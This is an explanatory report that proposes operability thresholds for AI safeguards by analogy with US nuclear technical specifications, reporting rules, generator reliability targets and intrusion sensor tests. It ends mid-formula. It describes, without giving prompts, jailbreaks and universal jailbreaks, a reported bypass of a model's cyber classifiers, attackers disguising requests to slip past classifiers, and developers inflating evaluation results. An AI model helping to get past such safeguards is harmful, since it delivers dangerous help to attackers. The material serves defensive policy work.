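# Operability criteria and degradation thresholds for probabilistic AI safeguards

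## Basic terms of nuclear operability rules and AI safeguards

Operability criteria are the rules by which nuclear power plant staff decide whether a piece of safety equipment counts as working. When a cooling pump fails its scheduled test, the operators declare it inoperable and then have a fixed time to repair it or shut the reactor down. AI developers also rely on safeguards, but they have no agreed limit for deciding whether a degraded safeguard still counts as working, how long they may keep it in service, or whether they should tell anyone outside the company. Suppose a classifier, a program that screens requests to an AI model and blocks dangerous ones, catches 97% of harmful requests one month and 94% the next. The share it misses doubles from 3% to 6%, but no rule determines whether it is now inoperable.

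A pump's flow is also a matter of degree, so the contrast is a little less stark than it looks. But nuclear rules set a threshold for that flow and attach duties to it.

### Technical specifications and the meaning of operable

Every US power reactor licence contains technical specifications, which list the equipment that must be in working order, the limits and tests that apply to it, and the actions the plant must take when a limit is not met. The governing rule dates from 1968 and is enforced by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Its current text, *§ 50.36 Technical specifications* in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), ties the specifications to the plant's safety analysis, the study of the accidents that the design has to withstand. For example, one NRC text explains that if the analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, the specifications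 impose the same limit.

The central element of the specifications is the limiting condition for operation, which the rule defines as "the lowest functional capability or performance levels of equipment required for safe operation". The condition is often a simple requirement, such as having two emergency generators operable. When a plant does not meet the condition, its operators must either shut the reactor down or follow the remedial action the specifications permit.

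Not every valve and gauge gets a limiting condition. The rule asks for one where any of four criteria applies:

- the item is an instrument that detects significant deterioration of the reactor coolant boundary;
- it is a variable, design feature or restriction that the accident analysis takes as its starting point;
- it belongs to the main line of equipment that would limit an accident;
- operating experience or a risk assessment has shown it to matter for public health and safety.

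The same rule also sets safety limits, which are stricter than limiting conditions and apply to the process variables that protect the physical barriers around the radioactive material. A reactor that exceeds a safety limit must shut down and may not restart until the Commission authorises it. Falling below a limiting condition is less serious, and the specifications usually allow time to correct it.

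The NRC's *Operability Determinations* (2019), a manual for the agency's inspectors, takes its definition of "operable" from the standard specifications. Equipment is operable when it can perform its specified safety function and everything it needs to do so is also working, including instruments, controls, electrical power, cooling water and lubrication. A mechanically sound pump is therefore inoperable if its cooling water has failed. Under the manual, equipment is either operable or inoperable whenever the plant is in a condition that requires it, even if staff have to use engineering judgement to decide which. The NRC calls that decision an operability determination.

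A surveillance test is a check that plant staff repeat on a schedule to show that equipment still meets its limit. Between tests, they may presume that equipment once declared operable remains so, unless there is evidence to the contrary.

### From failed test to repair or shutdown

An emergency diesel generator powers a plant's safety equipment when the normal supply fails. The NRC's *Clarification of the Term "Operable" as It Applies to Single Failure Criterion* (1980), a letter to all power reactor licensees with model specifications attached, uses the generator as a worked example. The model for pressurised water reactors, which is followed below, requires two such generators. Suppose one fails to start at its scheduled test.

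When the generator fails a surveillance test, the senior reactor operator on shift declares it inoperable at once, because the NRC manual gives a failed surveillance test as an example of clear inoperability. This starts the allowed outage time (called the completion time in current US specifications), which is how long the plant may keep operating with the generator out of service. The limit is 72 hours in the 1980 model, but individual plant licences can set other limits, and the manual mentions longer ones based on risk calculations.

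US safety systems have to meet the single failure criterion, which means the system must still do its job if any one component fails. Two generators meet it because either can fail and leave the other. With one already out, the plant still has emergency power but would lose it if the second failed. The NRC letter describes the outage time as "a temporary relaxation of the single failure criterion", a limited period in which to fix the equipment. The plant may keep running during that period because the second generator still works, which matters for any attempt to copy the rule elsewhere.

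During the 72 hours, pumps and valves that rely on the failed generator for emergency power are without that backup. Under a strict reading of the definition of operable, each of them would become inoperable too, with its own deadline. The model specifications make an exception. Such equipment still counts as operable as long as its normal power source is available and its redundant counterparts on the other side of the plant are operable.

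If a counterpart pump is out for maintenance, the exception does not apply and the operators can no longer use the 72 hours. They must bring the reactor to hot standby (chain reaction stopped, coolant still hot) within one hour, hot shutdown within the next six hours, and cold shutdown within the following 30 hours. The same schedule applies when both required containment spray systems are out.

Usually the staff repair the generator and return it to operable status within the 72 hours, and the plant doesn't shut down. If they miss the deadline, they must take the plant out of power operation and into a safe condition, even if the repair is an hour from completion.

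### Inoperable and seriously degraded

A separate set of rules, with its own threshold, governs what operators must tell the regulator. eCFR's *§ 50.72 Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* requires a plant to notify the NRC within eight hours of any event that results in the plant's condition, "including its principal safety barriers, being seriously degraded". eCFR's *§ 50.73 Licensee event report system* requires a written report within 60 days of discovery, and lists serious degradation separately from breaches of the technical specifications.

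"Inoperable" describes a piece of equipment, while "seriously degraded" describes the plant as a whole, so the second is not a worse grade of the first. The failed generator is inoperable, and its failure starts a clock, but the plant may be far from seriously degraded because the second generator remains. The two reporting rules also cover events that could have prevented a safety function, but for those events they expressly exempt the failure of a single component when redundant equipment in the same system was operable and available. A generator that fails its test on Monday and returns to service on Wednesday may therefore never require a report under either criterion.

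Conversely, fuel damage can be reportable even if no pump or generator has been found inoperable. The NRC's *Event Report Guidelines*, published in September 2024, explain "seriously degraded" mainly in terms of the barriers that contain radioactive material: the metal cladding of the fuel rods, the boundary of the coolant system, and the containment building. In one example, readings during operation suggested that between 6 and 12 fuel rods had failed. After shutdown, inspectors found failed fuel in 136 of the 157 fuel assemblies, with holes through the cladding of about 300 rods. Machining debris from an earlier repair had worn through the metal. The event was reportable because the failures exceeded the expected number and were unique or widespread.

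This case is closer to AI safeguards than the generator is. Plant operators expect a few fuel rods to leak, much as developers expect a classifier to miss some requests. The operators must report the leaks when the count is well above what they expected.

The two regimes overlap in one case. When operators begin a shutdown that the technical specifications require, they must notify the NRC within four hours, and a written report follows once the shutdown is complete. The shutdown triggers this reporting whether or not any barrier has degraded.

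| | Inoperable | Seriously degraded |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | A required item of equipment | The plant, including its principal safety barriers |
| Consequence | Repair within the allowed time, other permitted action, or shutdown | Notice within eight hours, written report within 60 days |
| Example | One of two diesel generators fails its test | Far more fuel rods leak than the plant expected |

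Both ideas also appear in Part 53, the NRC's newer framework for licensing reactors. The eCFR text of Part 53 keeps limiting conditions for safety-related equipment, and its wording for the eight-hour report is nearly the same as the older rule's. The older reporting rule may change, because the NRC proposed a broad revision of its reactor regulations in September 2026. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists changes to the requirements for reporting non-emergency events, which include the eight-hour report.

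### AI safeguards and their error rates

An AI safeguard is a technical measure that stops an AI system from giving dangerous help, such as help with making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Three kinds provide most of the protection. Refusal training changes the model so that it declines harmful requests. Classifiers are separate programs that read the request, the model's answer or both, and block what they rate as dangerous. Usage monitoring looks for signs of misuse across many conversations, so that the developer can investigate or close an account. Monitoring often acts after the model has answered, so it is better at limiting repeated misuse than at preventing a first success.

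A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, so that a user can obtain a harmful answer. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, so the user doesn't need a new one for each request. Tests differ in how many requests count as "most", and a claim about universal jailbreaks means little without that number.

The standard measures of a safeguard are all ratios of counts. The table below gives invented results for a model that has both refusal training and a classifier. The classifier screens each request first, and only requests that pass reach the model. For simplicity, every answer to a harmful request contains the harmful content.

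| Test requests | Sent | Classifier blocks | Model declines | Model answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, plainly worded | 1,000 | 970 | 24 | 6 |
| Harmful, with a jailbreak | 400 | 300 | 60 | 40 |
| Harmless | 10,000 | 100 | 99 | 9,801 |

Recall is the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches. For plainly worded requests, it is 970 out of 1,000, or 97%. The miss rate is the remaining 3%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. For the classifier alone, it is 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. Including the 99 harmless requests that the model declined raises it to about 2%.

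The refusal rate is the share of a given set of requests that the model declines, and it can mislead unless the set is clear. The model declined 24 of the 30 plainly worded harmful requests that reached it, a refusal rate of 80%. It also declined 99 of the 9,900 harmless requests that reached it, a rate of 1%. A high rate is desirable only for harmful requests. The 80% does not describe refusal training in general, because it covers only the 30 requests that the classifier missed. With the classifier switched off, all 1,000 would reach the model, and the rate could be quite different.

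The attack success rate is the share of attempts, in a stated set of attacks, that obtain the harmful output. In the table, 40 of the 400 jailbreak attempts succeed, a rate of 10%. Unlike recall, which measures only the classifier, the attack success rate measures the classifier and the refusal training together.

The classifier catches only 300 of the 400 jailbreak attempts, a recall of 75%. Its recall is therefore 97% or 75% depending on what the testers send it, and a mixed test gives a figure in between. If 136 of 1,000 harmful test requests contained a jailbreak, recall would be 94%. The fall from 97% to 94% in the opening example could therefore come from a worse classifier or from an unchanged classifier and a harder test, whereas a generator's failure to start is less ambiguous.

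The nuclear definition of operable also applies fairly directly to AI safeguards, though this is an inference from the nuclear text and not an established rule. A classifier works only if requests pass through it and the system blocks the answers it flags, and monitoring works only if the logs are complete and someone acts on the alerts. If a software update disconnected a classifier with 97% recall from part of the traffic, the classifier would be inoperable in the same sense as an intact pump without cooling water.

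### What a threshold would have to contain

Nuclear practice suggests that a developer or regulator would need more than a single number to determine when a safeguard no longer counts as working. A backup generator has a stated safety function, which is to supply power when the normal supply fails. An AI safeguard would also need a stated function, and "prevent misuse" is too vague to test. It would then need a measurable quantity that reflects that function (perhaps recall or attack success rate), a scheduled surveillance test to measure it, and a limit based on an analysis of the harm at stake.

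A threshold for an AI safeguard also has to account for single bypasses, since someone may find a jailbreak while the monthly figures stay the same. The developer then has to decide whether the safeguard is inoperable, slightly weaker or unaffected, and an average over a test set may not help much with that decision.

The last two parts are the time allowed for repair and the reporting rule. The repair rule must specify how long the system may stay in service with a degraded safeguard and which compensatory measures must be in place during that time. Compensatory measures are temporary protections such as tighter monitoring or restricted access. The reporting rule needs its own threshold, an AI counterpart of "seriously degraded", and must specify who receives the report and by when.

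## How nuclear rules turn continuous measurements into a yes-or-no state

Reactor operators usually declare a pump operable or inoperable based on a reading on a continuous scale. The NRC manual on operability lists pump flow rate, valve closure time, valve leakage rate and the pressure at which a relief valve opens as values that staff can check against a limit. These values all drift as equipment ages, and a pump slightly below its limit is physically much the same as one slightly above it. For emergency generators and intrusion sensors, safety performance is itself expressed as a probability, so they are quite similar to an AI classifier with a certain recall.

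### Fixed limits on a measured value

In the simplest cases, the technical specifications set a numerical limit taken from the accident analysis. If a measurement fails to meet that limit at any time, the plant must declare the system inoperable. Many pumps and valves also have a second limit, from an American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) testing code. The code defines a "required action range" of poor readings for each component, which can begin well before the accident analysis limit.

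Suppose the accident analysis requires 1,000 gallons a minute from a pump, and flows below 1,050 fall in the action range. A test measures 1,030. The pump would still do its job in the accident, but if the plant has made the code's tests part of its surveillance requirements, its staff must declare the pump inoperable. The plant can then repair the pump, or its engineers may show by analysis that the lost flow does not impair the pump's function, set a new action range, and support a new decision that the pump is operable.

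The ASME code allows time to analyse test results, but the NRC manual does not accept that time as a reason to delay declaring a pump inoperable. Staff may recalibrate the instruments and repeat the test only after making that declaration, unless an instrument was obviously malfunctioning during the test. If they cannot explain an odd reading, they must attribute it to the pump and assess it on that basis. They also may not keep repeating a failed test until it passes if they have not found out why it failed.

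These rules would help when a classifier's measured recall falls, because the developer has an incentive to blame a harder test. Under the pump rules, the developer would count the fall against the classifier first and examine the test afterwards. The ban on repeated testing would also be useful, because a model's answers can vary from run to run and a developer could rerun a failed evaluation until it passed.

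### The operability determination

Many problems have no numerical limit to check against, such as a hot bearing, an error in an old calculation, or a manufacturer's report of a defective part. For these, plant staff make an operability determination, starting from the presumption of operability.

Under the NRC manual, that presumption ends only when the condition has a substantive effect on the equipment's function, or would have one in an accident. A question or concern alone is not enough. The effect has to fall within the mission time, which is how long the safety analysis relies on the equipment to run. Staff have to assess this without undue delay. If the presumption ends, the equipment isn't automatically inoperable, but the plant has to supply a further basis for calling it operable. This can be an analysis, a full or partial test, experience from similar equipment, engineering judgement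 or a mix of these. The senior reactor operator on shift then has to decide that the equipment is either operable or inoperable.

The operator judges how likely the equipment is to perform its function, then records it as operable or not. The standard is reasonable assurance, which the manual does not define as a percentage. Equipment may still count as operable when the evidence shows that failure has become more likely, provided the evidence still gives "a high degree of confidence" that it can perform its function.

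Equipment can therefore be degraded and operable at the same time. The NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a 2014 training text for inspectors, gives two examples. In the first, a diesel generator's design calls for a working room cooler, and the cooler fails. The generator may still be operable if analysis shows that it can run without the cooler at the current outside temperature, though that could change in summer. In the second, a component should be able to withstand 30 years of radiation, but engineers find that the analysis supports only 15. The component may remain operable if staff can reasonably expect it to work with the exposure it has had so far. In both cases, the plant still has to correct the problem at the first available opportunity.

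According to the same training text, "operable" is a stricter standard than "available", a term plants use when they track maintenance and risk. Equipment often counts as available if it is more likely than not to work. Many plants call a diesel generator available after maintenance once workers have cleared the maintenance tags, but they can't call it operable until it passes its surveillance test.

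A plant may not call equipment operable just because the accident it protects against is improbable, since the definition of operable assumes that the accident happens. The NRC does allow probabilities to influence how quickly the plant decides whether equipment is operable and repairs it. An AI developer who followed this rule would have to assume that someone is trying to misuse the model. The developer could not call a weak classifier operable just because very few users want to build a biological weapon, though that might affect how urgent the repair is.

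The plant determines whether equipment is operable, and the NRC checks a sample of these decisions. Under the NRC's current procedure, *Operability Determinations and Functionality Assessments* (2026), inspectors review at least 13 decisions a year at most sites with one reactor. They check whether the plant considered the likely causes and looked past the most obvious symptom. To challenge a decision, an inspector needs credible technical evidence that is new or different from what the operator assessed. For example, staff may notice a high bearing temperature during a generator test and decide that the generator can still be presumed operable. An inspector might then point out a rising trend that the staff missed, or a limit in the vendor's manual that is lower than the alarm setting.

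Older guidance split the procedure into two stages, an immediate decision based on the best information available and a "prompt" follow-up if staff needed more analysis. The NRC's *Change Notice 19-032* (2019) records a complete rewrite that removed the two stages. That version was still current in August 2026, according to the manual's contents list (NRC, 2026).

An operability determination is a way to reach a defensible decision when no limit applies, and AI developers could copy most of it now. They could name one person who has to decide, require a written basis, rule out "we are looking into it" as an answer, and let an outsider review a sample of the decisions. The evidence is the difficult part, because a developer who wants high confidence that a classifier still works after a jailbreak report has much less to calculate with than a plant engineer working out whether a generator will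 overheat at 20°C.

### Barriers that always leak a little

The reporting threshold, "seriously degraded", also depends on continuous quantities. The NRC's September 2024 guidance gives examples for each of the main barriers around the radioactive material. It contains few numbers of its own and mostly refers to limits in the plant's technical specifications, to the ASME code, or to what the plant expected.

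No containment building is perfectly tight, so each plant has a permitted leak rate. Containment counts as seriously degraded when the total "as-found, minimum-pathway" leak rate exceeds that limit. As-found means staff measure the leak before repairing or adjusting anything. Minimum-pathway means that where two valves close off the same pipe, only the tighter valve's leak rate counts. If the inner valve leaks five units and the outer valve one, the path leaks one unit, because the outer valve holds back the rest.

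As-found testing and the minimum-pathway rule would both be useful for AI. If a developer patches every known jailbreak the day before an evaluation, the result is weak evidence of how well the safeguards worked in the preceding months. An as-found test would be run before the patch. The minimum-pathway rule measures the barrier as a whole, as the attack success rate does. But the tighter of two valves in series limits the leakage through both, whereas a single well-chosen prompt may get past both the classifier and the refusal training.

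Steam generators contain thousands of thin tubes that separate the radioactive coolant from the water that becomes steam, and damage to these tubes is judged against two thresholds. The lower threshold is the "repair criteria", and the plant has to plug or repair any tube with enough damage to meet them. The higher threshold is the performance criteria, which require the tubes to be strong enough and to leak little enough in an accident. Under the NRC guidance, tubes that fail the performance criteria are seriously degraded, and the plant has to report this. A tube that is due for repair but not yet plugged does not count as seriously degraded if the performance criteria are still met.

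For fuel cladding, the threshold is the number of failures the plant expected. In the case of the 136 fuel assemblies with failed rods, staff used radioactivity in the coolant to estimate the damage while the reactor was running. They estimated 6 to 12 failed rods, which was too low by a factor of at least 25. Iodine-131, a fission product that escapes through holes in the cladding (here mostly pinholes), averaged 0.025 microcuries per millilitre during operation. After shutdown, it rose to 11.45, more than 450 times the average.

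AI developers could make a similar mistake with usage monitoring. In live traffic, they can count only the misuse that some detector has flagged, so their count leaves out the requests that matter most, which every detector missed.

In a second fuel case in the NRC guidance, staff tested the fuel during a shutdown by "sipping", which means checking for fission products that leak from individual assemblies. They found four confirmed leakers and 12 possible ones. Further tests and help from the fuel vendor showed that the 12 were sound and that their readings came from fission products trapped in deposits on the fuel. This time the plant did not have to report the event, because four leakers did not amount to serious degradation.

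The guidance also exempts a failure from reporting under this criterion if it results from normal, expected wear of a kind that the plant's maintenance programme already identifies as acceptable. But damage is not exempt just because it results from ageing. At another plant, six flanges on the reactor vessel leaked because their gaskets had gradually deteriorated, and about half of one section of a supporting ring had corroded away. That event was reportable because the damage to the coolant boundary was worse than the ASME code allows.

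If carelessly applied to AI, the exemption would defeat the rule. Everyone expects classifiers to miss some requests and people to find jailbreaks, so a developer could call almost any decline normal. The exemption works for nuclear plants because plant staff record what they expect before the failure occurs and the code sets an outer limit. An AI developer would at least need to record an expected miss rate on a stated test at launch and treat any rate well above it as abnormal.

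### Generators with a target failure rate

On any given day, a diesel generator is either operable or inoperable. This status is separate from how often the generator starts when the plant needs it. The NRC training text defines unreliability as the probability that equipment fails when called on. The 72-hour repair limit does not account for past failures, so a generator could fail every month, return to service within three days each time, and never exceed the limit.

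Reliability targets come from the rules on station blackout, in which a plant loses all alternating-current power, both from the grid and from its own generators. The NRC's *Station Blackout* (1988) is a guide to meeting those rules that covers how long a plant must be able to cope without power and the reliability of its emergency generators. A later NRC review of the guide found no issues to correct.

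The Nuclear Management and Resources Council (NUMARC, 1989), an industry body, wrote a reliability programme to go with the targets. The programme aimed to keep generators at their target reliability and to put extra effort into any plant whose generators fell significantly short. NRC staff compared it with their own draft guide and found the two largely identical on this subject.

A target such as "starts 95% of the time" is hard to apply to one machine because staff observe only starts and failures, not the probability. The draft guide therefore counted failures. As the NRC described it, a generator that failed 3 of its last 20 start demands was on "strong alert", and the guide listed actions for the plant to take. NRC staff also cited the alert as an example of their remaining differences with NUMARC, so the choice of trigger was not purely statistical.

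If each start is independent, the binomial formula gives a generator with a true reliability of 97.5% about a 1% chance of three or more failures in 20 demands. The chance rises to about 8% at 95% reliability and about 79% at 80%. The trigger therefore rarely flags a generator that is 97.5% reliable and usually flags one that is 80% reliable, but it is poor at distinguishing 97.5% from 95%.

A fall in generator reliability from 0.975 to 0.95 doubles the failure rate from 2.5% to 5%, just as the classifier's miss rate doubled in the opening example. In a review of the blackout rule's results, the NRC estimated how much more often blackouts would lead to core damage after such a fall. Analysts have a model that converts the generator's higher failure rate into a change in accident frequency, but they have no comparable model for the classifier.

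Someone also has to decide which events to count. The NRC guide on emergency power sources covers which start demands and failures are valid. AI testers face the same problem when a jailbroken model gives a vague, incomplete or wrong answer. Two teams can report different attack success rates from identical transcripts if they disagree on whether such answers count as successes.

Generators have a long shared record. INEL, a national laboratory in Idaho, estimated their reliability from plant reports covering 1987 to 1993, then compared the estimates and their margins of uncertainty with the blackout targets. Many plants run similar generators under similar rules, so their records can be pooled. Pooling records for different companies' classifiers would be much harder.

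A poor reliability record has milder consequences than a failed test. According to the NRC training text, under the agency's maintenance rule a plant whose equipment misses its performance criteria sets goals, monitors the equipment more closely and takes corrective action until performance recovers, but does not have to shut down for that reason. An AI regime could make the same distinction. A disconnected classifier is like a generator that won't start, and calls for an immediate response. A slow rise in the miss rate is like a generator with too many recent failures, and could be handled with closer monitoring and corrective action. The comparison is imperfect, because each generator failure leaves a machine that needs repair, while a single missed request may leave nothing broken.

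### Sensors with a required detection probability

The sensors along a nuclear site's perimeter are the closest match to an AI classifier. Both must pick out rare hostile acts from mostly harmless activity, and the people they are meant to detect may try to evade them. The NRC's *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (1997) sets the design goal of detecting a person weighing at least 35 kg who runs, walks, crawls, jumps or rolls through the perimeter.

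The same guide sets a goal of at most one false alarm and one nuisance alarm per zone per day, where a zone is typically no more than 100 metres long. A false alarm has no cause outside the system, while a nuisance alarm has a real but harmless cause, such as an animal. Sites gather data for a year after installing a new system and can then set rates that suit their own conditions. A limit is needed because a sensor that sounded constantly would detect every intruder but be useless. Likewise, an AI classifier that blocks every request has a recall of 100%, so a minimum recall is of little use without a maximum false positive rate.

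Security engineers also state the detection goal as a probability with a confidence level. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Unified Facilities Guide Specifications* (2023), model contract text for military construction, has a section on both. One form of the requirement, from military rather than NRC practice, is that each zone must detect more than 90% of intrusions, demonstrated with 95% confidence. To pass, a zone needs at least 49 detections in 50 trials. This pass mark of 98% is higher than the required rate because a sensor that detects less than 90% of intrusions could score above 90% in 50 trials by luck. As a result, a sensor that really detects 95% of intrusions would fail more often than it passed.

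Engineers can write a pass-or-fail test for a safety function even when the function is a probability and its failures are routine. This is the strongest evidence in nuclear and security practice that AI safeguards could have operability limits, and it holds up fairly well when we account for adversaries. The NRC's rules for power reactors presume that adversaries are determined and knowledgeable, so in its guide the NRC generally prefers sensors that cover a volume of space, which are harder to defeat. An intruder can see a taut wire but can only estimate where an invisible microwave beam ends. Where one sensor isn't good enough, the NRC recommends adding another that works by a different method, so that the intruder has to defeat both at once.

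But the detection figure covers only the ways of crossing the zone that the testers tried. The guide addresses other routes with rules on site layout. Sites must not leave trees, poles or sensor mounts where an intruder could use them to bridge the zone, and the gap beneath it must be too small for a person to pass through undetected. These rules work because a person can cross a strip of ground in only a limited number of ways. This approach is harder to apply to AI safeguards because nobody has a comparable list of the ways to phrase a request.

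The NRC's *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (2023), a draft revision of the 1997 guide, has separate guidance on operability tests and performance tests for sensors. Roughly, an operability test checks that the sensor alarms at all, and a performance test checks how well it detects intrusions. A developer could likewise send a known harmful request through the classifier every hour and measure the classifier's recall less often.

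The limits can also go out of date, even for fences and human intruders, which change fairly slowly. The NRC's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* found the 1997 guide "technically out of date", partly because newer sensor technologies need different approaches to testing and acceptance.

### What the limits depend on, and what AI safeguards lack

Engineers set a pump's minimum flow by calculating how much water will remove a given amount of heat. There is no accepted way to calculate the harm that follows when a classifier's recall is 94% instead of 97%. That harm depends on what the missed requests were for, who sent them, and whether those people could have found the answer elsewhere. This gap is serious, but it may not prevent regulators from setting a recall target. People chose the targets for generator reliability and sensor detection rates by weighing risks rather than deriving them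 from physics, and someone could choose a recall target the same way, though with much less evidence.

Fuel cladding, generators and sensors all have an expected failure rate, so staff can recognise an abnormal one. A developer can measure an AI safeguard's miss rate at launch and use it as the baseline, but that baseline soon goes out of date. Developers often replace models and classifiers, and each replacement starts with no operating history. The INEL study, by contrast, drew on seven years of reports on machines that changed little in that time.

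Most importantly, AI safeguards do not face stable demands. A backup generator faces much the same task in a grid failure from one year to the next, but attackers study classifiers for weaknesses. They can also try many prompts remotely at low cost. Once one attacker finds a jailbreak, others can copy it the same day, whereas a gap in one site's fence does not let intruders into every other site. A classifier's real-world recall can therefore fall sharply even though the classifier itself has not changed.

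AI safeguards do best on repeatable testing. A developer can send the same 1,000 requests to a classifier every night, at little cost and with no wear on the equipment. If recall on that fixed set falls, something in the system has changed, and a limit would catch it. It is harder to infer from the result how the classifier will perform against real attacks. The NRC prefers staff to test equipment under the conditions in which it must do its job. If they can't, they have to set the pass mark by extrapolating from the test conditions to the real ones. Engineers can do this for a pump, but there is no established way to extrapolate from last month's jailbreaks to next month's. A limit on a fixed test set can therefore show that a classifier has broken, but not that it still stops the people who are trying to get past it.

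## What an AI safeguard must do and which figures show it

The choice of what to measure for an AI safeguard depends on what the safeguard must do, which someone has to define first. For a pump, the safety analysis already defines this, so setting a minimum flow makes sense.

No safeguard could block all jailbreaks, so operability should not require it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks. If operability required stopping every jailbreak, all safeguards would be inoperable from their first day in service, and the label could not distinguish a good classifier from a disconnected one. This criterion would also count a jailbreak that gets help with scanning a public website the same as one that gets working ransomware.

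A usable definition of a safeguard's function must specify what help the safeguard must withhold, from whom, and under which attacks. For Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, Anthropic has published a detailed description of the help that the cyber classifiers must withhold.

### Fable 5's four categories and its safety margin

Fable 5 uses the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected partners because the model is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 is open to the public, so its classifiers have to block dangerous uses of that skill. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories, ranging from clearly dangerous to clearly harmless.

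| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
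| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow everything; any block is probably an error |

When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system passes the request to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which may still answer it. A tester who counted every helpful reply as a failure of the safeguard would therefore overcount its failures.

The large fraction of blocked requests in the third row is deliberate. The classifiers stop requests that are probably harmless and let through only those that look clearly safe. Anthropic calls this the safety margin. The company made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models and accepted that this would frustrate legitimate users.

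Because of the margin, a safeguard can be bypassed and still perform its function. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it reaches only the margin, narrow harmful if it obtains some specific dangerous help, and universal if it obtains a whole class of such help. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its classifiers should have stopped it from revealing. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and classed the bypass as minor. By that reasoning, the classifiers had made an error but could still perform their function, much as a steam generator tube can be worn enough to need plugging but still strong enough to withstand an accident.

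The comparison is limited because engineers can measure the wall of a tube, whereas Anthropic shows its margin in diagrams without a scale. An outsider therefore can't tell how much of the margin a given jailbreak has used up. Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the answer, also decides which side of the line a bypass falls on.

The line can also move when the safeguard has not changed. One item in the high-risk category is defined by what other widely available models cannot do, so a competitor's new release can take tasks out of it. The required flow for a reactor pump, by contrast, does not depend on the pumps at other plants. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, takes a similar approach to capability in a draft rating scale. A bypass that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero for capability gain, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across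 capability gains*.

Developers also change what a safeguard must block. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September 2026 announcement of the next version, says users may now have the model find software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. A prompt that tricked Fable 5 into finding flaws in source code, which counted as a bypass in July, would therefore be ordinary use in September. A statement of a safeguard's function needs a date and a version number, just as a plant's technical specifications do.

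For example, the function of these safeguards could be stated as "withhold working help with prohibited and high-risk cyber tasks from users without vetted access, under any attack in a stated set." A bypass into the margin would then be a defect to repair, and a universal jailbreak in the prohibited category would be a loss of function. This wording does not settle whether a narrow jailbreak that obtains one kind of dangerous help would be a defect or a loss of function.

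### Recall and the false positive rate

Recall on a fixed set of harmful requests is the easiest figure to produce, and it shows whether the classifier still detects what it detected at launch. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier and said that it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure measures recall on a single technique, so it is good evidence that the classifier blocks that technique but very little evidence that it will block new ones.

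Measured recall can stay at 97% while protection falls. Attackers may switch to methods that the test set does not contain, or the developer may have trained the classifier on the test requests or close variants of them. The developer can also keep recall high by blocking more requests of every kind, including harmless ones.

Suppose the classifier scores each request and blocks those above a cut-off. Assume that the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of the same width, and that the cut-off catches 97% of the harmful requests and blocks 1% of the harmless ones. Attackers then learn to make their requests look more innocent, the harmful scores drift down, and recall falls to 94%. The developer can lower the cut-off to bring recall back to 97%, but the false positive rate then rises to about 2.3%. With ten million harmless requests a day, the classifier would wrongly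 block about 228,000 instead of 100,000. It is now worse at telling the two kinds of request apart, even though its recall is the same as before the attackers adapted.

Those numbers are invented, but developers do face the trade-off. Anthropic said its new classifier also flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. Its biology safeguards are a more extreme case. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, and a classifier that blocks almost everything can easily have excellent recall.

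Like a criterion for perimeter sensors, a criterion for an AI safeguard needs both recall and the false positive rate, measured on the same version at the same cut-off. False positives could reasonably be treated as only the developer's commercial problem if the cut-off never moved. In practice, customers complain about blocked requests and developers loosen the classifier, so a recall figure that depended on blocking nearly everything may not last. The criterion might require at least 97% recall and at most 1% false positives, each on a named test set.

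Separate recall figures for Fable 5's categories would also help. Suppose that under attack the classifiers still stop 99% of prohibited requests, but the share of margin requests they stop falls from 80% to 50%. They could still perform their function, but with a smaller safety margin, and the developer would have some warning.

### Refusal rate and attack success rate

The refusal rate on plainly worded harmful requests shows whether refusal training has worked, but it's a poor guide to what happens when someone attacks the model.

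Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, compared the safeguards of leading models for FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley. As a baseline, they sent each model 360 harmful requests, ten times each, without any jailbreak. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each gave harmful help on one of the 360 requests. When the team then tried to jailbreak the two models, it found 231 universal jailbreaks against Gemini 3.1 Pro with expert guidance and none against GPT-5.6 Sol.

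The baseline also shows why a figure for one layer can mislead. OpenAI's system stopped fewer than 3% of the chemical requests before they reached the model, yet GPT-5.6 Sol gave no harmful help with any of them. A regulator who looked only at the outer filter would have failed the system in a domain where its safeguards as a whole worked. Google's filters stopped at least 97% of the biology requests but none of the cyber requests.

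A tester also has to decide what counts as a refusal. A model may apologize and then give the instructions anyway, or agree to help and supply nothing useful. Timm and colleagues therefore judged the substance of each answer. If apologies counted as refusals, the refusal rate could stay flat while the model produced more and more harmful content.

The attack success rate measures the whole system under attack, but its main weakness is that it's an average. A test of 1,000 attacks in which ten work every time gives a rate of 1%, and so does a test in which every attack works one time in a hundred. The first result is more worrying, because an attacker can reuse any of those ten at will. If a developer blocks many weak attacks while one strong new one appears, the average may not change.

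Low rates also add up over repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

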